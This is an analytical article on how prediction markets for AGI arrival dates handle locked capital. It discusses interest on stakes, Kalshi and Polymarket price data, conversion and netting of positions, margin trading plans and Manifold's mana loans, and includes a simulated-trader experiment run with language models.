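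People who expect AGI soon have a particular reason to want interest on their stakes. Many of them also expect AI to make companies much more valuable, so by betting they give up the return on the stock market or on shares in AI chip makers. Those investments would pay off if AGI arrived and would probably keep some value if it didn't, whereas a YES share would then be worth nothing.

The trader who thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years can buy YES at 50 cents. With 3.5 percent interest, she expects to get back 71 cents. She would get only 61 cents by investing at 4 percent, so the interest is enough to make her buy. But if she expects stocks to return 10 percent a year, she would stay out, because her 50 cents would grow to 81 cents there. The bet stops being worthwhile once her other investments return more than about 7.3 percent a year.

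Holding stakes in shares distorts the market's probability if the event itself moves the stock market. Suppose every trader gives AGI a 20 percent chance by the deadline, and expects a fund share worth $1 today to be worth $3 if AGI arrives and $1.50 if it doesn't. A YES, which pays one fund share if AGI arrives, is worth 0.2 × 3, or $0.60, on average. A NO, which pays one if it doesn't, is worth 0.8 × 1.5, or $1.20. Because YES accounts for a third of the total, traders who care only about expected dollars would pay a third of a fund share for it, and the market would show 33 percent. If they instead expected AGI to wreck the economy, the price would be below 20 percent.

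An exchange could run the same question in both interest-bearing dollars and fund shares. If people traded actively in both, the difference between the two prices would give some indication of how traders expect AGI to affect the stock market. None of the three platforms above settles its contracts in shares.

Gebele and Matthes describe a related design in crypto, in which the collateral is a token that earns interest, such as TYD from the platform TrueO. This pays interest on every position without a reward programme, but at something like a lending rate, so it does little for someone who wants the return on shares.

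A platform could also use its own money to pay more than the going interest rate. Kalshi does this for perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of an asset such as bitcoin or gold and never expire. It pays 7 percent on the money backing them, double its standard rate, but only until the programme has paid out $7 million. An exchange seems unlikely to do the same for ten years on a question that few people trade.

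### An experiment with simulated traders

Nobody can yet measure from market records how well paying interest works. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, Kalshi had been paying interest for sixteen months and Polymarket for five, so no market that took two years to settle had paid it from start to finish. Maresca therefore built artificial markets in which language models traded on events whose true probabilities he knew.

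Each session had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 and each starting with $10,000. Written instructions gave five of them a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. Maresca had dropped cautious traders after trial runs in which they rarely bet. The event's true chance was either 5 or 95 percent. The traders didn't know this chance, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. They then traded YES and NO shares for ten rounds through an order book like Kalshi's. Afterwards they divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one modelled on the American stock market.

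In half of the sessions, the event was four days away and the outside investments earned almost nothing. In the other half, it was two years away, and over that period the safe investment returned 8 percent and the risky one returned 20 percent on average. In half of the sessions in each group, traders also earned interest at the safe rate on the final market value of their shares. Each of the four combinations had 100 sessions.

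| Average at the end of trading | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth held in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Total trading volume | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |
| Bid-ask spread, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

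The longer wait added 0.72 points to the price's error, and interest cut that added error to 0.12 points, a reduction of 83 percent. The price also drifted away from what the traders believed, as one would expect if they saw the error but had better uses for their money. The estimate of the reduction is imprecise. Judging by its reported significance, interest could have removed anywhere from about a tenth of a point of the added error to all of it.

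The result also depends on the price used. Maresca's main figures use the last trade, as Kalshi does. At the midpoint of the bid-ask spread, the two-year wait added 0.40 points to the final error, but both this increase and the improvement from interest could be due to chance.

Interest had a much larger effect on participation than on accuracy. Traders in the two-year markets held 16.9 percent of their wealth in shares without interest and 61.6 percent with it. Even traders with a high tolerance for risk held less than 50 percent in the two-year markets without interest, compared with more than 80 percent in the other three conditions. Maresca thinks the increase in participation matters more than the gain in accuracy, partly because thin markets are easier to manipulate.

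Liquidity recovered less well. Among markets that paid interest, the spread at the end of trading was still more than a cent wider in the two-year markets than in the four-day markets. One possible reason is that Maresca's interest matches only the safe return, so traders who post offers could still expect to earn more in the stock market.

Because the error was so much smaller than theory predicts, Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem of distant events. But the design made large errors unlikely. After 200 draws, the traders' estimates typically fall within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth, so the first offers are already close to the right price. Traders forecasting AGI have no comparable evidence. For an event with a 5 percent chance, two years away and with 4 percent interest available elsewhere, the no-trade band runs from 4.6 to 12 percent. Maresca's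 prices started near the bottom of that range and stayed there. He didn't test whether traders would push a price of 12 percent back down to 5, which is the harder job in a real market.

The experiment also left out most of what happens during a long wait. Trading ended before the two years began, so nobody could sell early, need the money for another bet, or see their interest fall with the price. In the model, traders received the interest in cash, based on the final price, as soon as trading closed. In practice, that is closer to interest on the money staked than to the interest the exchanges pay.

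It is uncertain whether language models handle risk as people do. Maresca argues that they suit this question because the cost of locked money is a matter of rational calculation, and other research has found such models to be at least as rational as people in economic games. But in one transcript he prints, a trader with a medium tolerance for risk holds 56,257 YES shares priced at 6 cents, about a third of its wealth. That price implies a roughly 94 percent chance of losing the bet, and few people who describe themselves as moderately cautious would risk a third of their savings on it. The experiment makes it plausible that interest draws in a good deal more money, but the jump from 17 to 62 percent is weak evidence of how much more real people would commit.

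### Near-certain prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Real prices provide a rougher test. If interest offsets the cost of waiting, near-certain shares should trade closer to a dollar on a platform that pays it. A share that is sure to pay a dollar in a year is worth 96.2 cents to someone who can earn 4 percent elsewhere, and 99.5 cents if the share itself earns 3.5 percent interest.

Gebele and Matthes compared Kalshi with Polymarket, again leaving out markets that allow early conversion into cash. For each week before a market's end, they took the price that only one in a thousand observations exceeded. On Kalshi, this price was closer to a dollar than on Polymarket over most horizons, and it fell less as the time to the market's end increased.

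One would expect interest to produce that pattern, though Gebele and Matthes don't claim that it did. The two platforms also differ in their users, fees, subjects and ways of settling disputes. Polymarket's traders may have been comparing their bets with crypto lending, while many of Kalshi's customers would otherwise have left the money in an American bank.

Comparing Polymarket before and after it introduced rewards would remove most of these differences, but the time left in its markets also changed. Before the 2024 election, the near-certain prices that Gebele and Matthes used came from markets with a median of about 144 days left to run. After the rewards began, the median was about 38 days, too short for waiting to cost traders much.

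### Rewards that widen the discount elsewhere

Polymarket's decision to reward only some markets could make prices less accurate in the others. According to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*, anyone can exchange a dollar for one YES and one NO share, and exchange the pair back for a dollar at any time. A trader who does this in a rewarded market earns 4 percent on a position that is always worth about a dollar, without betting on the outcome.

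Gebele and Matthes warn that this gives traders a nearly safe 4 percent return on the platform itself, so they will want at least as much from unrewarded contracts. A trader whose spare cash on Polymarket earns nothing might pay 99 cents for a NO share that is almost certain to pay out $1 in a year. Once she can earn 4 percent on a pair of shares, she won't pay more than about 96 cents. This would increase the discount on unrewarded contracts, including those on AGI, since the March list had nothing on AI. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

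Such pairs would also raise open interest in the rewarded markets without adding information to their prices, and Polymarket's treasury would pay for it. Kalshi avoids the problem by paying the same rate on cash and on every position, so traders there have no reason to hold both sides for the interest.

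## AGI contracts on exchanges with and without interest

Kalshi and Polymarket both list a contract that pays if OpenAI announces by December 31, 2026 that it has achieved AGI. Kalshi pays interest on every position, including this one. Polymarket's 4 percent reward covered no AI events in March 2026, so its AGI contract probably earned no interest. Comparing the two contracts is a poor test of whether interest helps, because the wait is short, little money is at stake and the exchanges differ in many other ways.

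### Prices for the same announcement

Solflare showed Kalshi's contract at 15 percent in April 2026. Polymarket's stood at 14 percent on May 11, according to Orrery, a site that tracks the exchange. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put it at 12 percent on June 3. Polymarket's price had moved 1.5 points in the week before May 11. The gap of one to three points between the exchanges could easily come from comparing prices a month or two apart, especially since the chance of an announcement shrinks as the deadline approaches.

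Interest should make the Kalshi price the lower of the two. Kalshi pays interest on the value of a position, so a NO share at 85 cents earns almost six times as much as a YES share at 15. Doubters therefore gain more than believers from trading there, and their selling should push the YES price down. The no-trade band roughly indicates how far.

| Kalshi contract | YES price, April 2026 | Width of the no-trade band without interest | Width with 3.25% interest |
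|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 15% | 2.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 6.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 13.6 points | 2.7 points |

*Outside return of 4 percent a year, no fees. Kalshi paid 3.25 percent in early 2026.*

Interest could move the price of the contract that both exchanges list by two or three points at most, no more than its usual monthly drift. It could move the price of the 2030 contract by about eleven points, but Polymarket's contract ends in 2026, so the exchanges can't be compared for 2030, where interest matters most.

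The interest traders give up on locked money doesn't explain Polymarket's 12 percent either. On June 3 the contract had 211 days to run. A doubter who gave OpenAI a 5 percent chance could have bought NO for about 88 cents and expected 95 cents at the end of the year, an annual return of roughly 13 percent. For her, buying NO would have had a higher expected return than savings earning 4 percent at any YES price above about 7 percent. Either the people watching this market thought the chance was well above 5 percent, or they didn't think the market was worth their time. The second is easy to believe, because 1,000 NO shares would have tied up more than $880 for an expected gain of about $66.

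A trader could in principle narrow the price gap between the two exchanges by buying YES where it is cheaper and NO on the other exchange. Suppose Kalshi had still shown 15 percent in June. Buying YES on Polymarket for about 13.5 cents, including the fee, and NO on Kalshi for 85 cents would have cost about 98.5 cents and guaranteed a dollar, provided both exchanges resolved the question the same way. Over 211 days, that is an annual return of about 2.7 percent, less than a savings account pays. Interest on the Kalshi half would have added 1.6 cents and raised the annual return to about 5.5 percent. So interest on even one exchange can make it worthwhile to correct a gap of a few points.

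Few people can collect it, though. Polymarket's main site sends American traders to a separate US site, and Kalshi pays no interest to users outside the United States. Traders outside the United States can therefore use both exchanges most easily, but they earn no interest on either.

### Trading in Polymarket's AGI contract

Polymarket opened the contract on October 28, 2025, according to a mirror of its page. By June 3, about halfway to the deadline, traders had exchanged $78,000, an average of about $360 a day. On May 11, Orrery showed $10 of trading over the previous 24 hours, yet the price had risen half a point. An order-book price can move with almost no trading because the displayed chance changes when someone posts or withdraws an offer.

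Struct's log of the latest trades in June covers about six days and eleven trades totaling 329 shares. Every trade had one of two accounts on one side. One account sold YES at 13 cents and the other sold NO at 88 cents, in effect buying YES at 12, so the spread was about one cent.

Fees seem to have cost everyone who traded with these two nearly half a cent a share. One user bought 15.38 YES shares for $2.08 and sold them three days later for $1.77. The quotes hadn't moved, but he lost 15 percent of his money to the spread and what look like fees. Such losses weaken the usual reply to the concern that long-dated contracts lock up money, which is that traders can always sell early. Selling early was expensive for YES holders, while NO holders lost a smaller percentage because nearly the same number of cents came off a share worth 88 cents.

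Standing offers in the order book totalled about $9,100 in both May and June. If either of the two accounts had stopped trading, the spread might have been much wider.

### Kalshi's distant contracts

Solflare's listing gives prices for Kalshi's AGI contracts but not the number outstanding. Kalshi's other distant contracts also earn interest, so they give some idea of how much trading the interest payments support over a long wait. An exchange dataset on Hugging Face includes quotes from April 2026 for contracts that close decades from now.

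| Kalshi contract | Best offer to buy YES | Best offer to sell YES | Last trade | Open interest (contracts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk visits Mars before August 2099 | 10¢ | 13¢ | 11¢ | 40,164 |
| Zohran Mamdani becomes US president before 2045 | 7.3¢ | 10¢ | 7.6¢ | 17,227 |
| Nick Fuentes becomes US president before 2045 | 16¢ | 18¢ | 16¢ | 17,091 |
| A supervolcano erupts before 2050 | 20.1¢ | 24.3¢ | 28¢ | 10,280 |
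| People colonise Mars before 2050 | 17.2¢ | 21.9¢ | 17.1¢ | 9,457 |
| A person lands on Mars before California opens high-speed rail, by 2050 | 30¢ | 34¢ | 28¢ | 6,654 |
| The world passes 2°C of warming before 2050 | 77¢ | 79¢ | 80¢ | 5,285 |

Traders had locked up about $40,000 in the Musk market and $5,000 in the warming market. These are small sums for Kalshi, which handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). Still, people do buy contracts that may not settle for twenty years or more.

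Interest alone doesn't guarantee even that much. In June 2026 Kalshi opened contracts on who will be the next secretary general of NATO, with a formal closing date in 2099. For the eight candidates in the Hugging Face data, open interest ranged from 55 to 476 contracts, and the spread was 5 to 7 cents. These contracts were new, but they will probably settle long before 2099 and were still far thinner than the market on Musk going to Mars, so a contract's subject evidently matters a great deal.

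The contract on Mamdani becoming president comes closest to measuring how interest affects a price. The mayor of New York was born in Uganda, and the US constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, so YES pays only if he wins an election after an amendment or a very surprising court ruling. A trader sure of NO could buy it for 92.7 cents and hold it for almost nineteen years. Without interest, she would earn 0.4 percent a year. Kalshi's 3.25 percent interest raises this to about 3.7 percent, close to the 4 percent she might get elsewhere.

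If every trader were certain of NO and could earn 4 percent elsewhere, the no-trade band for YES would extend up to 52 cents on an exchange without interest, but only to 13 cents at Kalshi's rate. Buyers were offering 7.3 cents. That also fits the idea that interest keeps doubters in the market, but it doesn't prove it, since the price could have been low from the start.

Stale prices were already affecting the interest that Kalshi paid. In four of the seven markets in the table, the last trade was outside the current quotes. A holder of YES on the supervolcano was earning interest on 28 cents for a share she could sell for only 20.1 cents, or about 4.5 percent a year on the sale price. A holder of NO was earning interest on 72 cents for a share that would sell for 75.7 cents. In thin markets, a stale price can therefore shift interest from NO holders to YES holders, or the reverse, until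 the next trade.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate interest

Several Polymarket contracts on AI have drawn far more trading than the AGI contract, though they were not on the reward list in March either. In June, Struct showed $1.82 million of volume in a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month. A similar contract on Alibaba had drawn $634,000, eight times as much as the AGI contract, even though NO was trading at 100 percent. By late October, a contract on the closing value of Anthropic's shares after its stock market listing had drawn about $3 million, according to The Korea Times. Traders seem to prefer questions that will be answered soon, and Polymarket attracted them without paying interest.

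Trading volume can vary a lot without any help from interest. Polymarket's AGI contract for 2025 had the same rule as its 2026 contract but an earlier date, and it drew $358,000 from 1,000 traders over its life, according to Struct. Polymarket didn't introduce its 4 percent reward for holding positions until the autumn of 2025. If trading in the 2026 contract continued at the pace of its first half, it would end with less than half the volume of the 2025 contract.

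Two things make the comparison less stark. The 2025 figure includes the last days before settlement, when large trades at 99.9 cents add a lot of volume but very little information. In one of these trades, a trader sold 1,750 NO shares, about five times as many as changed hands in the 2026 contract over those six days in June. Polymarket also collected no fees on the 2025 contract, but had collected $71 on the 2026 one by June.

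Comparing rewarded with unrewarded contracts on Polymarket doesn't help much in measuring the reward's effect on liquidity, because Polymarket chooses which events to reward. Its March list included several contracts with the same deadline as the AGI contract, such as those on whether Vladimir Putin or Benjamin Netanyahu would leave office before 2027, so the AGI contract's length doesn't explain its absence. If Polymarket picks events that already interest many traders, rewarded markets will look more liquid than unrewarded ones even if the reward has no effect.

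Kalshi and Polymarket's main site serve largely separate groups of traders. Kalshi used to depend heavily on customers of Robinhood, an app popular with small American investors, but Gouker finds that it now depends on them much less. About $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in quarterly volume came from parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has reportedly reopened an inquiry into whether Americans can reach Polymarket's main site.

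The exchanges also offer different terms to those who post standing offers. A Kalshi filing with the commission describes market makers who must keep quoting prices and may hold larger positions than other traders before the exchange questions them. Polymarket instead pays rewards to anyone who keeps offers in the order book. A narrower spread on either exchange could come from these arrangements and have little to do with interest.

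Paying interest doesn't protect traders on either exchange from insiders. OpenAI decides whether to make the announcement, so some of its employees could know about it in advance. Someone who offers YES at 13 cents earns very little if the buyer is just curious, but loses 87 cents a share if the buyer works at OpenAI and has seen the draft. A cautious trader would respond by offering fewer shares or asking a higher price. In *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, Drew describes how companies are trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Still, the same risk hasn't kept people out of more popular questions. Drew reports that bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

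All the AGI prices above come from before September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the model had achieved AGI (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his post alone wouldn't settle either contract. But claims like his could easily bring in new traders and move prices by more than interest would, so prices from the spring are a poor guide to the last months of a contract that closes in December.

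Kalshi's records would allow a better test. Customers who keep less than $250 on the exchange earn no interest but trade in the same order book as everyone else. If customers just above that threshold hold noticeably more of the 2030 contract, relative to the 2027 one, than customers just below it, interest is a likely reason. Some people may add money just to reach the threshold, which would make the result less clear, and small accounts may behave differently from the large ones that could correct a wrong price. Polymarket could run a cleaner experiment by adding its reward to some long-dated contracts at random.

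## Netting and converting positions to free locked money

Paying interest makes it cheaper to leave money on a platform. A platform can also return some of the money before settlement if a trader's positions guarantee her a minimum payout. She can't lose that part of her stake, so the platform doesn't need to hold it.

### Merging a YES and a NO share

In the simplest case, a trader exchanges a YES and a NO share in the same contract for a dollar, which Polymarket's *How Positions Work* calls a merge. Kalshi makes this exchange automatically when someone buys both sides of a market, according to its *Collateral return*.

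Merging makes buying the opposite share equivalent to selling, and it lets collateral leave the platform. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) explain in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* that when a YES holder and a NO holder both want to sell, and their asking prices add up to a dollar, Polymarket can merge their shares and split the dollar between them.

Anyone can merge positions in the AGI contracts on both exchanges. But merging ends the bet, so it doesn't help a doubter who wants to hold NO until 2030.

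### Converting NO shares when only one outcome can win

Polymarket goes further in what it calls negative-risk events, which are groups of contracts in which exactly one outcome will happen. For example, an event on the year OpenAI announces AGI could have the outcomes 2027, 2028, 2029 and "later", which includes never.

A NO share on 2027 pays in the same cases as YES shares on 2028, 2029 and "later" combined. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes how a trader can exchange the NO share for those three YES shares. Exchanging a single NO share returns no cash, but exchanging NO shares on two or more outcomes does. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit*, an outside review of the code, describes the same feature.

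Suppose a trader holds one NO share on 2027 and one on 2028. At least one of them must pay out, so she is sure to get $1, and she gets a second dollar if the announcement comes in 2029 or later.

| Year of the announcement | NO on 2027 + NO on 2028 | $1 in cash + YES on 2029 + YES on "later" |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 | $1 |
| 2028 | $1 | $1 |
| 2029 | $2 | $2 |
| Later or never | $2 | $2 |

The general rule is

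m NO shares = (m − 1) dollars + one YES share on every other outcome

A NO share pays $1 minus the payout of the matching YES share, so m NO shares on different outcomes pay m dollars minus the payout of the m matching YES shares. One YES share on each outcome in the event pays exactly $1 in total, so the m matching YES shares pay $1 minus the payout of the YES shares on the remaining outcomes. The m NO shares therefore pay m − 1 dollars plus the payout of those remaining YES shares.

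If YES costs 10 cents for each of the three years and 70 cents for "later", a trader who bets against all three years pays $2.70 for her NO shares. She can convert them into $2 in cash and a YES share on "later" worth 70 cents. Her bet stays the same, but she has 74 percent less money locked up.

### The price of a near-certain NO share

Conversion should also move prices. Suppose it is the start of 2027 and everyone is sure that OpenAI won't announce AGI before 2030. Let D be the value today of a dollar paid at settlement, as in the discount model used earlier for Polymarket's near-certain shares. Over three years at 4 percent a year, D is 0.889, so a NO share in an ordinary contract would trade at about 88.9 cents.

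In the linked event, NO shares on the three years convert into $2 plus a YES share on "later", which is worth D. The three are therefore worth 2 + D together, and each is worth a third of that. For m shares, the average price is

(m − 1 + D) / m = 1 − (1 − D) / m

With m = 3, this is 96.3 cents. If the price fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy all three for $2.85, convert them at once, and hold a share worth 88.9 cents at a net cost of 85 cents.

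The formula treats all the shares as settling at the same time. If Polymarket settled the 2027 contract at the start of 2028, the three prices would differ somewhat. A 1 percent conversion fee would lower them by about a cent.

But this helps less than it seems to in forecasting when AGI will arrive. Each of the three years now shows a 3.7 percent chance, which is much closer to the truth than 11.1 percent. The three still add up to 11.1 percent, though, and "later" trades at 88.9 cents, so the event as a whole shows the same false chance of an announcement before 2030 as a single contract would. Splitting the three years into 36 months would raise each NO share to 99.7 cents without changing the total.

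### Evidence that conversion works

Gebele and Matthes looked for this pattern in Polymarket's price history, using the same measure of near-certain prices as in their comparison with Kalshi. Over most horizons, the top prices in linked events were closer to a dollar than those in ordinary contracts. Among linked events, top prices were generally closer to a dollar in events with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. The differences were clearest at medium and long horizons and disappeared as the contracts neared their end, as the formula predicts.

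Gebele and Matthes consider this cleaner evidence than the Kalshi comparison because it comes from a single exchange, but it isn't an experiment. An event with eight outcomes is more likely than one with three to include a hopeless outcome, and NO on a hopeless outcome should trade near a dollar even without conversion. Linked contracts made up 30 percent of all Polymarket contracts through 2025 but 76 percent of the researchers' sample of long-running, near-certain contracts. Using only contracts with the very highest prices reduces this problem but may not remove it.

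A second test relies on Polymarket's conversion running in only one direction, from NO to YES. Suppose the four YES prices in the AGI event add up to $1.03. The four NO shares then cost $2.97, and a trader can convert them into $3 immediately. If the YES prices add up to 97 cents instead, she can buy all four for a guaranteed dollar, but Polymarket won't exchange them for cash, so she may have to wait three years to collect the three-cent profit. Traders would probably correct the first error much more often.

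Gebele and colleagues replayed Polymarket's order books for a sample of hours between mid-April and mid-May 2026. They found 36 episodes in which NO shares were too cheap relative to the YES shares and cash they convert into, and 2,098 in which the YES shares were too cheap. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no conversion, the two kinds of mispricing were about equally common, though the periods and systems differ too much for a strict comparison. They also estimated that traders had made $1.086 million from conversions and only $32,000 from buying complete sets and waiting. Competition has reduced the profits, and the median gain on a conversion fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026.

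A prototype would also run the conversion in the other direction. It needs a final list of outcomes, which an AGI date event has from the start because a "later" outcome covers all remaining dates. The conversion would be harder for an event on which company will announce AGI first, because that company might not exist yet. Polymarket handles new entrants with unnamed placeholder outcomes and advises traders to ignore them until they are named.

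### Why conversion doesn't replace interest

Gebele and Matthes argue that Polymarket needn't pay holding rewards on linked events, because conversion already returns much of the money. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a post by the founder of a trading-software company, gives reasons to doubt this by comparing two linked events on Polymarket. The event on the next Super Bowl, about nine months away, earned no reward, and $30,000 would have bought every NO share on offer against the Seattle Seahawks. The event on the 2028 presidential election did earn the reward, and it took about $600,000 to move JD Vance's price by a tenth of a point.

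The comparison shows little about how much the reward matters, because a presidential election attracts more traders than one football team's chances with or without a reward. But it does show that a linked event can be very thinly traded. This can happen because, by the identity, conversion returns cash only to people who bet against at least two outcomes. Someone who buys YES on AGI arriving in 2029 gets nothing back, and neither does someone who bets only against 2027, so both need interest on their locked money.

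Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2026 is a single yes-or-no question, so its holders have no other outcomes to convert their positions into.

### Nested dates

Several "before date X" contracts can pay out together. If the announcement comes in 2027, both "before 2028" and "before 2030" pay out. So the rule for events with one winner doesn't apply, but pairs of these contracts can still guarantee a payout.

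Suppose that at the start of 2027 a trader buys YES on "before 2030" for 45 cents and NO on "before 2028" for 71 cents. She pays $1.16 in total.

| When OpenAI announces AGI | YES on "before 2030" | NO on "before 2028" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| In 2028 or 2029 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She always gets at least a dollar back, so she is in effect betting 16 cents that the announcement will come in 2028 or 2029. If the exchange treats the two contracts separately, it locks up $1.16 for that bet. She gets the guaranteed dollar back by the start of 2028, because either OpenAI has made its announcement by then or the NO share wins. On a platform that pays no interest, that dollar earns her nothing for a year.

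The table below gives the chance she must assign to an announcement in 2028 or 2029 before the pair is worth buying.

| Return available elsewhere | Interest on stakes | Chance needed if the exchange locks $1.16 | Chance needed if it locks $0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 22% | 18% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 17% | 16% |
| 10% | None | 33% | 21% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 26% | 19% |

*No fees. The second dollar, if she wins it, arrives at the end of 2029.*

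Releasing the sure dollar matters most where stakes earn no interest and for traders who have better uses for the money. On an exchange that pays 3.5 percent interest, a trader who would otherwise keep her money in savings gains little from the release.

Kalshi nets such pairs. Its help page, *Collateral Return*, calls this "directional" return and gives an example based on the number of passengers screened at American airports in a day. A trader buys YES on more than one million for 80 cents and NO on more than three million for 70 cents. At least one of the two contracts must pay $1, so Kalshi takes 50 cents from her account instead of $1.50. The same netting works for contracts on dates.

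Netting would also remove inconsistencies between dates, such as the one-cent gap between Manifold's "before 2038" and "before 2039" questions. An exchange with directional return would give a trader her dollar back as soon as she bought that pair, and she would keep the extra cent. If the contracts were active, someone would correct such a gap within minutes.

Netting or converting positions would not change the level of prices. A doubter who holds only NO on "before 2030" can lose everything she paid, so she has no guaranteed payout to return early, and the range of prices at which she won't trade is as wide as before.

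### Limits on the returned money

Collateral return is off by default for new Kalshi users. Kalshi decides for each event whether the feature applies, and it can't change that decision once anyone has placed an order in the event. A trader who turns the feature on may later be unable to sell a position because she has already received part of its payout.

Suppose the NO share in the 16-cent pair rises from 71 to 80 cents and she wants to sell it. The remaining YES share wouldn't guarantee a payout on its own, so Kalshi takes back the dollar it returned and credits her with 80 cents. She therefore needs 20 cents in her account to complete the sale, even though it is profitable. If she holds a thousand pairs and has spent the returned $1,000 elsewhere, she needs $200.

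Polymarket's main site doesn't link nested dates. Its separate US exchange has a netting rule, but the rule covers only bets against several outcomes of which only one can happen (*Mutually exclusive collateral return*). A trader can use the returned money in other events but not in the event that produced it. If she has spent it, the exchange rejects her order to close the position.

Solflare displays Kalshi's three OpenAI deadline markets as one event, and they have the structure that directional collateral return requires. Traders can check whether Kalshi has enabled it for them, because Kalshi publishes the type of collateral return in its data for each event.

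An exchange could avoid the problem by listing each year separately. A trader who expects an announcement in 2028 or 2029 would then buy YES on those two years for 16 cents in total, and the exchange would need no rule to release locked money. But people who want to bet on "before 2030" would have to buy several shares and pay the bid-ask spread on each.

### Borrowing against shares

Netting returns only money that a trader can't lose. To free more, she has to borrow. In margin trading, she pays part of the price and a broker lends her the rest, with the shares as security. She pays interest on the loan instead of giving up the return she could earn on that money elsewhere. A skilled trader who earns 10 percent elsewhere would do better to borrow at 6 percent for a bet on AGI than to use her own money, but someone whose alternative is a savings account would usually do worse by borrowing.

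Borrowing to buy shares creates the risk of a forced sale. Suppose a doubter buys 1,000 NO shares on "before 2030" at 56 cents, using $280 of her own money and a $280 loan. If the price of NO falls to 35 cents, the shares are worth $350, and only $70 would be left after repaying the loan. The broker will ask for more money or sell the shares to protect the loan. If it sells, she takes the loss even if OpenAI never announces anything and each share would have paid a dollar. A wave of claims like the one about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 could push a price that far for a week.

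Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Pushes Prediction Markets Into Derivatives Territory With Margin Plans* warns that forced sales and sharp price moves become more likely where liquidity is uneven, as it is for AGI contracts. Polymarket's had only about $9,100 of standing offers in the spring, so a broker selling a few thousand NO shares could have pushed the price down and triggered further sales.

The lender is at risk too, because a real AGI announcement would send NO from 56 cents to almost nothing before anyone could sell. A sensible lender would therefore lend only a small part of the price, or charge a lot. Polymarket shares are transferable crypto tokens, so a crypto lender could accept them as security without Polymarket's involvement, but shares in the AGI contract would make poor security for the same reason.

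### Margin trading in 2026

Kalshi took its first step towards margin trading in March 2026, when the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, approved its affiliate Kinetic Markets as a futures broker. The Paypers' *Kalshi gains margin trading licence for institutional clients* notes that Kalshi still needed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to approve changes to its rules before anyone could trade without paying in full. On May 18, a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) urged the commission to prohibit margin trading on event contracts, especially for retail customers.

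Kalshi applied to the CFTC on September 22 to offer margin trading on event contracts. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, reports that the application left out sports, culture and "mentions", which are bets on what someone will say in public. Keely (2026), in *Kalshi Seeks CFTC OK For Event Contract Margin Trading*, says the aim is to attract more institutions. Only traders who meet certain capital requirements would qualify, according to CoinGape's *Kalshi Seeks CFTC Approval to Offer Margin Trading on Event Contracts*. By late November there was no public sign of a decision.

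CoinGape lists the eligible subjects as "economic, financial, political, commercial, and other objectively verifiable events". An AGI contract might fit the last category. But Kalshi's AGI contracts pay when a company states that it has achieved AGI, and a strict reader could call that a bet on what someone will say. Solflare lists them under science and technology, which suggests they would not be excluded.

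Kalshi has also found a way to let collateral earn a return without lending anyone money. In November, Srinivasan (2026), in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin*, reported that Kalshi's clearing house, which holds collateral and pays winners, would accept US government debt in place of cash. A trader who could back a 2030 AGI contract with Treasury bonds would keep the interest on them until the contract resolved. Srinivasan links the change to Kalshi's planned perpetual futures on single stocks, and Kalshi hasn't yet announced it for event contracts.

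## Manifold's loans against open positions

Manifold has lent its users mana against their open bets, on and off, since 2022, while Kalshi's traders are still waiting for permission to borrow against event contracts. Manifold originally offered the loans to make long-dated questions worth trading. Because mana is play money, Manifold can create whatever it lends. It takes a loss only when a borrower's bets go so badly that she can't repay.

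### From weekly to daily loans

Congdon (2022) noted in May 2022 that Manifold had been trying out loans for placing bets. On August 22, Manifold (2022) replaced its early code with a version that lent traders back part of their stakes every Monday. The new code based each loan on the amount a trader had invested, regardless of what the shares would sell for, and this caused problems later.

Manifold then replaced weekly loans with daily ones. An undated help page, from when users could turn 100 mana into a one-dollar charity donation, gives the rate as 2 percent a day of whatever part of a stake Manifold hadn't yet lent. A trader who bet 1,000 mana was lent 20 the next day and 19.60 the day after. Manifold said this made it worthwhile to bet on markets that wouldn't resolve for months or years. A user commenting on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) remembers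 a rate of 4 percent "a long time ago".

Manifold added real-money prizes in the spring of 2024, a change covered in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024). In *Why pivot*, SG, one of its founders, told users that the site wasn't working as a business and that paying cash prizes meant treating mana as a debt the company owed. Manifold cut the charitable value of mana tenfold. Users had until May 1 to donate at the old rate, according to the forum post *you probably want to donate any manifold currency this week*, and those with mana tied up in long bets couldn't easily donate it in time. Manifold offered some of them medium-term loans so they could donate. Traders who used the site then say it stopped its ordinary loans as part of the same change.

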